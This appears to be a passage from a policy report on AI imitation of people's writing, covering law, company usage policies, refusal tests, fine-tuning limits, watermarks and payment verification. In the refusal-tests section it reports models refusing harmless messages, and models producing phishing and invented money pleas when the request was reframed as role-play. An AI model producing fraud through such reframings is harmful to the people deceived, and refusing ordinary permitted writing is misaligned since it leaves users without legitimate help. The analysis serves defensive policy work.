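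Grammarly, the maker of a popular writing assistant, sold something similar. Its Expert Review feature, launched in August 2025, gave paying users AI feedback on their work "inspired by" well-known people. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, the people used ranged from Stephen King and Steven Pinker to obscure academics. Some were dead, and the company doesn't appear to have sought anyone's permission. The journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action against Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026. The company has disabled the feature and says it will redesign it to give experts control over how they appear.

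The two sides describe the use of the experts' writing differently. Pixel Envy's *Grammarly Is Facing a Class Action Lawsuit Over Its A.I. ‘Expert Review’* quotes Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, as saying that the feature drew on "publicly available information from third-party LLMs". That sounds like a general model relying on its training data, in which case the more obscure academics may have contributed little more than their names. The complaint, as summarised in *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors*, alleges that the company used hundreds of experts' names and published work.

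Yet the legal claims, brought under California and New York law, all centre on the unauthorised commercial use of people's names, according to Claim Depot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists names without consent*. A claim that Grammarly had copied how Angwin edits would have been much weaker, because US law gives people no general right over their style.

### Parody, scholarship and consent

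Many imitations of real people are legitimate. Biographers quote and paraphrase their subjects, with or without permission, and students learn to write by copying authors they admire. The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed to the experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on his books. People who train an assistant on their own email use the same methods as an impersonator, so banning those methods would stop them too.

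It matters more whether the audience knows who produced the words and whether the imitated person agreed. An imitation can meet one condition without the other. A politician's ghostwritten article may mislead readers about who wrote it, but the politician has approved it and can be held responsible for it. Users of Expert Review could tell that the feedback came from software, but the experts had not agreed to take part.

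Parody doesn't need the subject's consent, but it does depend on readers recognizing it as parody. In 1998 Alan Clark, a Conservative politician known for his published diaries, won a case in the English High Court over a spoof column in the Evening Standard. The column was called "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary" and had his photograph at the top. It named its real writer, Peter Bradshaw, and explained that he was imagining Clark's entries, but the judge found that the layout still misled a substantial number of readers. The newspaper could have published the same jokes if it had made their authorship clear enough. The court based its decision on what readers believed and did not give Clark any ownership of his diary style.

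### What existing law covers

This table sets out the main laws and proposals discussed below.

| Law or bill | Does it cover imitated writing? | Main condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wire fraud law | Yes | A scheme to obtain money or property | In force |
| Federal Trade Commission impersonation rule | Yes | Posing as a government body, a business or someone who works for one | In force, without a section on individuals |
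| California and New York name and likeness laws | Only if it uses the person's name | Commercial use | In force |
| Texas law on financial exploitation | Yes, it lists "written text" | Financial exploitation | In force since September 2025 |
| Texas law on online impersonation | Doubtful | Visual material on social media, with intent to harm or defraud | In force since September 2025 |
| NO FAKES Act | No | A copy of a voice or visual likeness | Senate committee approved it in June 2026 |
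| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In part | Disclosure | Start date of August 2026 |

Fraud law generally applies regardless of the tool used. US wire fraud law covers anyone who uses electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property through false statements, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a model wrote them. But the law usually wouldn't cover a forged opinion piece that isn't used to get money or property.

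Texas has laws that apply more specifically to AI. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) argues that the state needed a new law because its existing offences of identity fraud and online impersonation did not explicitly cover AI scams. That overstates the gap, because the online impersonation offence already covers messages sent in another person's name with intent to harm or defraud, however the sender wrote them. The clearer contribution of the new law, the Texas Legislature's *Liability for Financial Exploitation* (2025), is to let victims sue to recover their losses, damages for mental anguish and the offender's profits. The attorney general can also seek up to $1,000 for each day the material circulates.

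The definition covers images, audio, video, "written text" and other media made or altered with AI or other software "with the intent to deceive". Legislators also removed a defence for people who had disclosed that they used AI, so a small label would not excuse a scam. But the law covers only material spread for financial exploitation, so it would fit a forged plea for money much better than a fake political essay.

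A second Texas law deals with impersonation directly but seems to leave out most writing. The Texas Legislature's *Liability for Online Impersonation* (2025) covers the use of someone's "name, voice, signature, or likeness in visual material" on social media without consent. A forged text post would probably not count if "in visual material" applies to the whole list, but using the person's name might be enough if it applies only to "likeness". The impersonator must also have intended to harm, defraud, intimidate or threaten the injured person, and the imitation must be "virtually indistinguishable from an actual person", a test that doesn't fit text well. The law exempts satire and parody.

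#### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November 2026, the US Department of Justice announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to lead its work on AI crime. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* that it will pursue foreign states, criminal gangs, and people or firms that use AI for fraud. The name follows a presidential order telling agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The task force will also absorb a unit that the department created in January to challenge state AI laws in court. States have passed much of the law on names and likenesses, so the task force could challenge a state's rules on AI imitation if the department objected to them.

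The task force has no new offence to enforce. On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance on how prosecutors should judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. This may encourage companies to watch for misuse, but it gives the imitated person no new right to sue. The department also took action in more than 400 scam cases, against more than 800 defendants, between March and November, according to its *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown on Scammers* (2026). That total covers scam networks and online fraud in general, so it doesn't show how often anyone imitated a particular person.

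### Why the federal impersonation rule leaves out individuals

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a rule against impersonation, but it protects institutions. The *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* prohibits people from falsely posing as a government body, a business or an "officer" of either, or falsely claiming their endorsement. "Officer" includes employees and agents as well as executives. The rule applies only if the deception is likely to affect someone's choice of goods or services, or their conduct regarding them.

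The rule therefore covers many impersonations of real people, as long as the impostor poses as them in their job. It would cover an email to a customer from a false chief executive, and most likely the messages from false literary agents. It is less clear whether a self-employed author such as Friedman is a business under the rule, which defines one as an "entity that provides goods or services". Someone who posed as a retired teacher to sell a diet book would probably not break the rule.

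To close this gap, the FTC proposed *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), which would have added a ban on impersonating individuals. It also asked whether to hold companies liable for supplying tools, including text generators, when they knew or had reason to know that people were using them for harmful impersonation. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, submitted examples of false celebrity endorsements and fake dating profiles and took part in a hearing on 17 January 2025, according to its timeline in *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*.

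The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted the change. In June 2026, *Title 16 Commercial Practices* in the eCFR, the government's online list of regulations, still showed only the rule's definitions and its bans on impersonating government and businesses. In September, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether to update the rule to address advertising platforms' part in promoting impersonation scams. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's complaint that platforms "profit from optimizing online ads" whether or not the advertiser is legitimate. Such a rule could help people in Hanks's position if it covered celebrities, but it would do little about a forged book or essay that nobody advertises.

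The FTC can act against some false endorsements of individuals without the change. Its separate rule on reviews and testimonials bans businesses from creating false celebrity testimonials, including written ones. The agency can also treat impersonating an individual as an ordinary deceptive practice, although recovering victims' money is harder without a specific rule.

### Rights in a name, a voice and a face

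Many US states give people a right of publicity, which lets them stop others from using their identity commercially. California's statute covers a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness. New York's prohibits the unauthorised use of a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade. Neither statute lists writing style, so an imitated writer has to rely on the use of their name. That is easy when the name is on the cover of a book but harder when somebody posts a fake essay for free, because they may not be advertising or selling anything.

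People can also sue under federal trademark law when a false credit or endorsement confuses buyers. In 1992, an appeals court ruled that a studio could not market a film as "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man", because King had not helped make it, but could say that the film was based on his story. The wording of a credit can therefore decide the outcome, and "inspired by" is safer than a claim that someone took part. This doesn't settle the Grammarly dispute, because a company can infringe a person's right of publicity without misleading anybody.

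The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control digital copies of their voice and visual likeness. People and companies could be liable for producing or distributing a copy without permission (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, the latest step recorded in LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). The full Senate and the House of Representatives would still have to pass it.

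Senators had some disagreements about the bill despite the vote. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) reports that Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about free speech, while Alex Padilla pointed to the duties the bill would place on platforms. The bill excludes some copies that the First Amendment protects, according to Piracy Monitor's *US bi-partisan support for AI deepfakes bill*, and would override future state laws on digital replicas.

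None of this would help someone whose writing had been imitated. A 2025 Texas bill, Schwertner and Parker's *An Act relating to digital replication rights*, had the same limit. It defined a digital replica as a realistic, computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness" of a person. Under definitions like these, a forged statement could count as a replica if a cloned voice read it aloud, but not if it appeared only in print.

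### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Both requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give systems already on the market more time to meet the marking requirement.

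The duty to label deepfakes doesn't cover text, because the Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that falsely appears authentic. A separate duty covers AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A fake article on public health might therefore need a label, but a fake romance novel under a real author's name would not, and a private message wouldn't either because it isn't published.

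Article 50 also doesn't require the imitated person's consent. A chatbot that imitates a living therapist could meet the duty to inform users by telling them they are talking to a machine, and still give advice in her name without her permission.

### Should the law protect a writing style?

Copyright protects an author's particular words, not their general style. It is most useful against crude imitations, such as the reviews in which Gemini copied whole sentences from its samples. If a model wrote new sentences in the same style, the author would have a much weaker copyright claim, even if readers found the imitation more convincing. Whether a developer may train a model on the author's books is a separate question, and winning that dispute would not give the author a right over their style.

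The best argument for a new right over writing style is that the law already protects a person's voice. In 1988, an American appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue Ford over a commercial in which a hired singer imitated her voice, though the commercial used neither her name nor her picture. A columnist with a well-known style could ask for the same protection, especially now that a fine-tuned model can imitate famous authors better than trained writers can. Supporters could add that the law should not treat a forged voicemail and a forged email differently when both carry the same message.

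But a voice identifies a person far more reliably than a paragraph does. Even experts on Dennett's work often mistook a model's answers for his. Most readers would not recognise an unsigned passage, which is presumably why people who forge someone's writing put that person's name on it. A law about names can then deal with them.

A right over style would also cover people who had copied nobody. If authorship software wrongly matches about one in ten pairs of product reviews, a reviewer who compared her work with that of 1,000 strangers would find about 100 apparent imitators, even if none of them had read her. Courts could require proof of deliberate copying, but she could seldom get it. The easiest people to sue would be parodists and admirers who work openly under their own names.

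A narrower right would cover only false attribution. British law already has one, which lets people object when someone publishes a literary work that falsely names them as the author, even if nobody lost money. Clark used it alongside a claim that the newspaper had passed off the diary as his. US law has no general equivalent for writing, since its federal statute on artists' rights covers only visual art. A similar American right, with an exception for clearly labelled parody, would cover the books sold under Friedman's name and could also cover a fake essay that nobody was selling. It would not cover Expert Review unless users thought the experts had written the feedback, and would be little use against a scammer nobody can find.

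## Tests of refusals, limits on fine-tuning and watermarks

Courts and regulators usually act after somebody has been deceived. Companies that run language models could act earlier by training them to refuse to write as a particular person. But a ghostwriter and a fraudster may type the same request, and the harm depends on what they do with the text.

Suppose a user gives a language model twelve emails by Nadia Brandt, an invented company director, and asks for a short note in her style telling Tom in accounts to pay a new supplier by Friday. The request doesn't show whether the user is Brandt, her assistant or a stranger who found the emails in a leak. It also doesn't show whether the supplier exists or which account the user will send the note from. Directors send notes like this all the time, so a payment and a deadline are weak evidence of fraud. If the user added that Brandt must never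 find out, the model would have a good reason to refuse, but a fraudster has no need to mention it.

### What the companies forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all forbid deceptive impersonation, though they define it differently. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, list "impersonation" alongside deceit, fraud, scams and spam, without defining it. Another clause covers using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Its examples are a photorealistic image and a voice, and it doesn't mention writing.

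Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, forbids users to impersonate real people in order to falsely attribute content to them or mislead audiences about where it came from. The policy exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. It also bans phishing and building tools for "scaled impersonation".

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids impersonating anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". Meta forbids using its open-weight Llama 3 models to impersonate another individual "without consent, authorization, or legal right", and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* keeps the same wording.

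| Company | What makes impersonation a breach | A labelled chatbot of a living person who hasn't agreed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not defined, but listed with fraud and deceit | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Misleading people about who produced the content | Probably allowed |
| Google | Deceiving people without disclosure | Probably allowed |
| Meta (Llama) | Lack of consent, authorisation or legal right | Forbidden, unless the maker has a legal right |

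The last column is based on a reading of the impersonation clauses only, and other rules might apply. Neither kind of clause helps a model decide how to handle the Brandt note, because the request doesn't show whether she consented or what Tom will be told.

These general rules also apply to customised models. OpenAI's *Service terms* make anyone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT, called a GPT, solely responsible for what they upload and what the GPT writes. GPTs use instructions and uploaded files rather than fine-tuning, so these terms are only a rough guide to how OpenAI treats fine-tuned models.

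Anthropic forbids people to train an AI model on Claude's output without permission, a rule that mainly affects honest users. Nicolicioiu and colleagues build their email assistant by having a language model invent a plausible request for each of the user's real emails, then training a model on the pairs. Someone who used Claude to invent the requests would need Anthropic's permission, even if every email was their own.

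### What happened when researchers asked

Developers train models to refuse requests that break such rules. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), many developers say this is one purpose of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. Tests of whether this training makes models refuse impersonation requests have so far been small, and most are old.

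Iofinova and colleagues asked five models from 2024 to write four messages: an angry resignation, a confession to stealing from a friend, a letter asking parents to promote an online art shop, and a plea for a $200 loan through an unfamiliar payment site. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 and Phi-3.5 wrote all four, though GPT-4o wrote the resignation only after the researchers confirmed that they wanted an angry email.

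Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to write the resignation and the confession but wrote the letter about the art shop. It recognised the loan request as phishing but still wrote a version that replaced the suspicious link with a request for a bank transfer, which a fraudster could use just as well. The two refusals would also have turned away anyone who really wanted to resign or own up to a theft. The researchers tried only these four requests and did not try to refine them, so these examples don't show how often the model refuses such requests.

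*IMPersona* had models pose as a particular person in conversation. Every model tested, including those with explicit safety measures, "eventually agreed" to take part in financial deception. In one published example, Claude posed as a student writing to their mother after a car accident. It invented a concussion and more than $2,000 in medical bills, mentioned that the parents had helped buy the car, and asked for money.

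The paper's introduction states that the models "readily agreed", but a footnote adds that many refused when the researchers asked them directly. The researchers got the pleas for money without ever telling the models to ask for any, and they don't report how many attempts this took. The experiment shows that a model can refuse an openly fraudulent request and still produce the same fraud while playing a role.

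Perplexity, an AI search service, refused a harmless task. Gupta and Ishihara had to leave it out of their study of imitated product reviews because of "repeated refusals", while the six other models wrote the reviews. The researchers attribute the refusals to policy and legal restrictions but give no details. The trigger may have been the request to copy a person's style, or the request to review a product that nobody had used. Anthropic and Meta both forbid fake reviews, so a refusal here isn't necessarily evidence of a safeguard against impersonation.

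The phishing trials are also informal tests of refusals. Commercial models wrote the messages for both the volunteer trial and the Instagram study. In 2025, Reuters reporters got several leading chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people, despite some initial refusals. These studies can't show how often models refuse, because researchers who need phishing messages will use models that cooperate. Determined users have repeatedly got past the filters on commercial models.

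Developers also test refusals themselves and publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A high refusal rate on openly criminal requests wouldn't show how a model handles the Brandt note. A more useful test would pair requests that differ only in whether the user reveals a plan to deceive, and report how often the model refuses both the honest and the fraudulent versions. Outsiders may hesitate to run such tests on OpenAI's models because the company's policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing".

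### Limits on fine-tuning

A company can also intervene when a customer fine-tunes a model, because the customer has to upload a collection of someone's writing before the model can learn that person's style from it. The company has more reason to intervene at this stage because fine-tuned models have produced the most convincing imitations.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, even by accident. Iofinova and colleagues worry that an untrained person who wants to hurt an acquaintance could remove the safeguards without knowing it. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on the emails of two Enron employees, and the resulting models wrote confessions of theft and requests for money in both employees' names. This doesn't show that fine-tuning removed any safeguards, because the original Llama 3 had complied with all four of the researchers' other requests. A company could measure the effect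 by running the same refusal tests before and after fine-tuning.

#### Screening the training texts

A company could scan the texts before training on them. The scan would catch collections of scam messages, and could catch published books or known leaks if the company had copies to compare them with. It would miss most material for imitating an ordinary person, because a few hundred polite emails don't look suspicious.

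The available evidence suggests that screening, if there was any, didn't stop people from imitating living authors. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living novelists through OpenAI's service. The purpose was research, not fraud, but OpenAI couldn't have determined that by scanning the books.

A company could also use authorship software to check whether the uploaded texts match the customer's other writing. Gupta and Ishihara's figures for product reviews imply that even the best threshold would wrongly reject roughly one honest customer in ten, if the distances between texts are roughly normally distributed. That estimate assumes the software compares two samples of the same kind of writing, each about 700 words long. The error rate would probably be higher if the software compared a customer's emails with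 the instructions they type to a chatbot.

The main drawback of screening is the loss of privacy. An email archive contains other people's letters as well as the customer's, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that people may be reluctant to give such personal data to an outside company. Their assistant avoids this by letting people train a model themselves. Stricter screening would give honest users another reason to train their own models.

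#### Proof of consent

A company could require customers to show that the person whose writing they upload has consented. For voice cloning, the person can read a consent statement aloud, and software can compare that voice with the customer's recordings. This doesn't work for text, because a typed statement contains almost no evidence of who typed it.

A more practical check would be to have customers prove they control the account the texts came from, for example by entering a code sent to it. This would stop a stranger who had only someone's public posts or leaked emails, but not a person who had taken over the account or a partner who knew the password.

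People training an assistant on their own email could pass this check in a minute. Biographers, parodists and scholars of dead writers often couldn't, though they may have good reasons to imitate someone without permission. A company could make exceptions for them. OpenAI already allows some otherwise forbidden uses case by case, and Anthropic lets users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards.

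*IMPersona* provides some evidence that requiring consent can work on a small scale. The researchers left out messages from anyone who hadn't agreed and let the owners of the data run the software themselves. But the study imitated only twelve people, all of them willing, and nobody was trying to get around the rules.

#### Identifying customers

Checking customers' identities would make it harder for banned customers to return under new names, and would give investigators a lead after a fraud was discovered. It wouldn't stop someone with no record of abuse or someone using stolen documents. It also wouldn't show whose emails a customer had uploaded unless the company checked the emails against the customer's name.

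Some companies have begun to check users' identities, but not everyone's. Anthropic may ask Claude users for identification, which an outside firm, Persona, collects and stores, according to Business Today (2026). VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026) reports that the privacy terms covering this took effect on 8 July for the free, Pro and Max plans. The terms don't apply to business plans or the developer platform, which someone would use to generate messages in bulk with their own software.

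OpenAI once relied more on approving customers' projects in advance. In February 2021 it clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to monitoring for violations. Its November 2026 policy requires prior approval in some cases, including national security and law enforcement uses and services that give other people direct access to its models.

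An identity check requires people who only want help with their own email to give a passport or licence to another company. It is riskier for people who write under a pseudonym for their own safety. There is little evidence on how much these checks reduce impersonation. A company could estimate this by introducing checks in some places before others and comparing how much impersonation it detected, though offenders might move to the places without checks.

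#### Watching outputs

Monitoring can reveal patterns across requests that aren't visible in any one of them. One note in Nadia Brandt's style is unremarkable, but an account used to write payment requests in the styles of 40 directors at different companies almost certainly doesn't belong to a ghostwriter. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using automated systems and human review to look for misuse, including fraud. Anthropic can warn, restrict or ban users its monitoring identifies.

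Monitoring has caught some deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. These were large operations with many accounts, and a jealous acquaintance who forges one message leaves no such pattern.

The cost to honest users depends on how rare fraud is. Suppose that people ask a service for a million messages in somebody's style, and 100 of the requests are fraudulent. A monitor that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest would flag

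90 + 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,089 messages

Fewer than one in a hundred of these drafts would be fraudulent. Human reviewers would have to read about 10,000 innocent people's drafts to find the 90 fraudulent ones, or the company would have to block them all automatically. Anthropic partly acknowledges the problem in its policy, which says that a user whose request is blocked hasn't necessarily broken a rule.

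A person who discovers an imitation could also report it, but the reporting system may not cover text. Google accepts complaints from people whose likeness someone has generated with its tools, but currently only for images and videos.

### Models that nobody supervises

All of these limits depend on a company controlling access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train and run it without sending their texts, name or requests to its developer. Meta's terms of use still forbid impersonation with its open-weight models, but Meta can't see whether people comply or recall copies they have already downloaded. Low-rank fine-tuning makes training such a model cheap, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues' assistant can run on Google's free Colab service.

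Iofinova and colleagues propose tighter control over downloads. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, already lets developers require people to register or get approval before downloading a model. But someone who obtains a model this way can upload an altered or identical copy without the same requirement. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that the site should use software that recognises similar models to enforce the original conditions on copies. They also suggest making tiny changes to the parameters of each downloaded copy, so that investigators could trace an unauthorised copy to the person who first downloaded it. This would help only if investigators obtained the model itself, not just a forged email written with it.

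A common reply is that most offenders won't bother to work around these safeguards. Gupta and Ishihara argue that wrongdoers tend to prefer cheap and simple methods, so they tested prompts a layperson might write. Marchal and colleagues reviewed media reports and found that most misuse involved easily accessible tools. Anthropic's report of propaganda offices using Claude suggests that even well-funded organisations find a hosted service convenient.

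The reply is partly persuasive, but the evidence for it is one-sided. Companies can detect misuse on their own services, but nobody can detect it on a private computer, so reports will mostly describe hosted tools whatever offenders use. Offenders may also switch tools if hosted models become stricter. Some criminals already sell subscriptions to text generators made for fraud, such as FraudGPT, which Iofinova and colleagues mention. These take no more skill to use than an ordinary chatbot.

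In a hypothetical group of 100 offenders, 80 start with a mainstream hosted tool. Its safeguards stop 40 of them, but ten of those 40 switch to an unsupervised model, so the safeguards prevent 30 of the 100 attempts. The real numbers are unknown, but stopping even some offenders is worthwhile if the safeguards don't hinder honest users too much. However, those who switch may produce better imitations, because small fine-tuned models have copied people's styles more convincingly than much larger prompted ones. Small open-weight models were also good enough for the Braunschweig phishing trial.

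### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise a model's output. Before writing each word, a model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In a common design, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the words in one half slightly more likely. The division changes from word to word and looks random to anyone without the key, so readers don't notice the pattern.

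A detector with the key can recreate each division and count how many words came from the favoured half. In ordinary human writing, the share should be close to 50%. Suppose that the watermark raises it to 65%. To avoid accusing people who wrote their own messages, the detector reports a watermark only when the count is at least four standard deviations above what chance would produce. For a text of n words, this means a count of at least

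n/2 + 2√n

| Words in the message | Favoured words needed | Chance of detecting the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 40 | 2% |
| 100 | 70 | 17% |
| 200 | 129 | 59% |
| 400 | 240 | 98% |

These figures treat each word as an independent draw. The detector would wrongly flag no more than about four human texts in 100,000 at any of these lengths. It works well on a two-page letter but would almost never catch a text message asking for help with a bill. A less strict detector, requiring only two standard deviations, would catch about half of watermarked 50-word messages but would also flag about one in 60 human-written messages of that length.

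Paraphrasing weakens the watermark because the replacement words are chosen without the key. If only half the words in the 400-word text still carried the watermark, the expected share of favoured words would fall from 65% to 57.5%, and the chance of detection from 98% to about 17%. Iofinova and colleagues cite research in which paraphrasing by a second model routinely defeated detectors. A user who edits a draft also removes part of the watermark, even without trying to hide anything.

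One proposed defence against paraphrasing is for companies to store everything their models write and search it for texts with a similar meaning. This defence can't cover text that people generate on their own machines. Watermarking has the same weakness, because the software usually adds the watermark while the model is choosing words, and someone who runs the model privately can skip that step.

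Even a perfect watermark would show only that a particular company's model produced the words. The real Nadia Brandt may well use that model to draft her emails, so if Tom's software found a watermark in the payment request, he still wouldn't know who had sent it.

### Detectors that need no watermark

Other detectors look for patterns common in machine writing, such as unusually predictable wording or very uniform sentences. They don't need a company's cooperation or a secret key, but they also work poorly on short texts and, according to the study of famous authors, on text from fine-tuned models. An employer's detector might therefore flag emails that honest staff drafted with a chatbot but miss a forgery from a model fine-tuned on the director's own messages.

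## Identity checks and reducing what is exposed

If a model can write in Nadia Brandt's style, Tom in accounts can't treat the wording of a payment request as proof that she sent it. Details about her life don't prove it either if she has posted them. Tom needs evidence that depends on something the imitator doesn't have, such as Brandt's phone, a word the two of them agreed on in private, or a secret key stored on her laptop.

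Checks of this kind, such as a call to the real director, expose an impostor whether or not they used AI. The FBI puts losses from business email compromise in 2025 at $3 billion, and iTnews reports that the bureau attributed just over $30 million of that to AI-written emails and cloned voices. The $30 million figure is probably too low.

### Callbacks and code words

A second-channel check means confirming a request through a different channel from the one it arrived on. The FBI advises looking up the supposed sender's phone number independently and calling it. If a friend writes from a new number or app, it suggests verifying the new contact details through a platform already known to be theirs.

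Checking someone's identity through a second route fails if the impostor supplies that route, as with the false lawyer in the alleged $129 million executive impersonation fraud. Heaton (2026) argues in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* that the fraud worked because the companies let a convincing voice authorise a payment, and that it didn't depend on perfect fakes.

A cloned voice is much less useful to an impostor if Tom hangs up and calls Brandt on the number in the staff directory, because the real Brandt should answer. The clone could still fool him if the impostor has diverted her number, or if he leaves a message and trusts whoever calls back. The FBI also suggests listening closely to tone and word choice, but warns that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one.

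Checking someone's identity by replying in the same chat doesn't work if their account has been hijacked, because the attacker can answer. According to *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attackers have got into thousands of individual accounts, where they can read messages and contact lists and write to the owner's contacts. In some cases they add their own device to the account while the owner keeps access.

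In November 2026, the French parliamentarian Éric Bothorel received a phishing link on Signal from an acquaintance whose account hackers had taken over, according to Meduza's *Russia’s FSB hackers launch new phishing attacks on journalists* (2026). The same campaign also compromised the account of the head of a cybersecurity company. Loupia's *Cyberattaques russes* (2026) also reports that the messages came from the hacked accounts of people the recipients knew. A recipient who checked the sender's name and number would have found nothing wrong.

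A code word can help even when the voice and phone number seem right. The FBI recommends code words for families, and Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns* reports that some officials also recommend them for teams. Sreedharan (2026), in *Deepfake Voice Calls*, proposes a phrase for payments above a set amount. Staff would agree on the phrase in advance, never on the call itself.

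A family's code word should not be a fact from someone's public record, such as a pet's name. If the family agrees on it by text message, someone who hijacks an account may find it in the chat history. A frightened parent may forget to ask for it, and an impostor who is a relative or former partner may already know it. The person receiving the call should have the caller say the word first, because saying it to an impostor gives it away.

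Apparently nobody has published a trial measuring how much callbacks or code words reduce losses. The case for them rests on how impersonation works and on advice from agencies and security firms.

### Signatures, badges and logins

With a digital signature, the sender's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and changing a single word of the message makes the check fail. A stranger who has read everything Brandt ever published can't produce her signature without her secret key.

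However, anyone with access to her unlocked laptop can sign a forgery, and malware may be able to do the same. Recipients also have to notice when a signature is missing, which they won't do if most genuine messages arrive without one. Email systems often sign messages on behalf of a whole domain, the part of the address after the @, so a fraudster who registers a domain one letter different from the company's can send mail with a valid signature for that domain.

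The meaning of a verified badge depends on what the platform checked. In November 2022, an impostor posing as the drug company Eli Lilly used a paid-for badge on Twitter to announce that insulin was free. Even a badge based on an identity document stays in place when somebody hijacks the account. Display names offer even less protection, since users choose their own. The person who posed as Marco Rubio on Signal typed in what looked like his email address.

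Stronger logins make accounts harder to hijack. A one-time code sent by text message stops a thief who has only the password, but a thief can also collect the code through a fake login page and enter it on the real site within seconds. Passkeys and physical security keys prevent this because they sign login requests only for the website address where the owner registered them. A fake site at another address gets nothing it can use, however convincing it looks.

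In early 2017, Google began requiring its more than 85,000 employees to use security keys. It said in 2018 that it had confirmed no successful phishing of their work accounts since then. That is a strong record, but it comes from one company and has no comparison group.

Attackers can still look for a weaker way in, such as a site that lets users fall back on a password, or they may persuade the owner to link another device or approve an outside application. *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Russian intelligence officers are now trying to steal the recovery keys for Signal backups. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) reports more than 5,100 complaints of a related fraud against bank customers since January 2025, with losses of over $262 million. A passkey would stop a false bank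 website from capturing a login, but not a caller from talking a customer into sending money.

### One payment request, with and without checks

Suppose Brandt is flying to a conference whose public programme lists her as a speaker. Tom gets an email in her style asking him to pay a new supplier £48,000 by tomorrow. The email says that the deal is confidential, that she can't talk, and that her solicitor will ring with the bank details.

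At a company without checks, Tom may reply to the email to ask whether she is sure. The sender's address differs from hers by one letter, so his question goes to the impostor, who says yes. Ten minutes later the false solicitor, who is part of the same fraud, calls him. Reassured by the reply and the call, Tom pays.

Suppose the company follows two rules that Sreedharan recommends. Before paying a new account, staff must call the requester on a number already on file and then get a second person's approval. Tom calls Brandt and gets no answer because she is on the plane. The call requirement protects the company only if the payment then waits or a named deputy confirms it. If staff may go ahead when a director is unreachable, an impostor only needs to pick a day when she is travelling, and can find one in her public record.

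The second approver helps most by checking independently. Suppose that Tom skips the call one time in five, and that his colleague Priya does too. If each has to make a separate call and their lapses are unrelated, the chance that both skip it is

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If Priya relies on Tom's assurance that he has checked, the chance of an unchecked payment stays at 20%. The real figure would probably fall between the two, because the same urgent email pressures them both.

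Now suppose the impostor has taken over Brandt's real email account. The address and any automatic signature are genuine, and her old emails are better writing samples than anything she has published. They may also name a real supplier. The call still works because it doesn't go through her email. If the impostor controls her phone number as well, Tom needs the code word or a conversation in person.

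These rules have to apply to calm requests too, because a patient fraudster can leave out the urgency and secrecy that Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* rightly treats as warning signs. The New York investment firm in the executive fraud case escaped only because a second department stepped in. Checking every new account adds a few minutes to each payment and occasionally makes one late.

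### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Some proposed systems would let people prove online that they are human without giving their names. These systems don't address Tom's problem, because the impostor who writes to him is human and could hold a valid credential.

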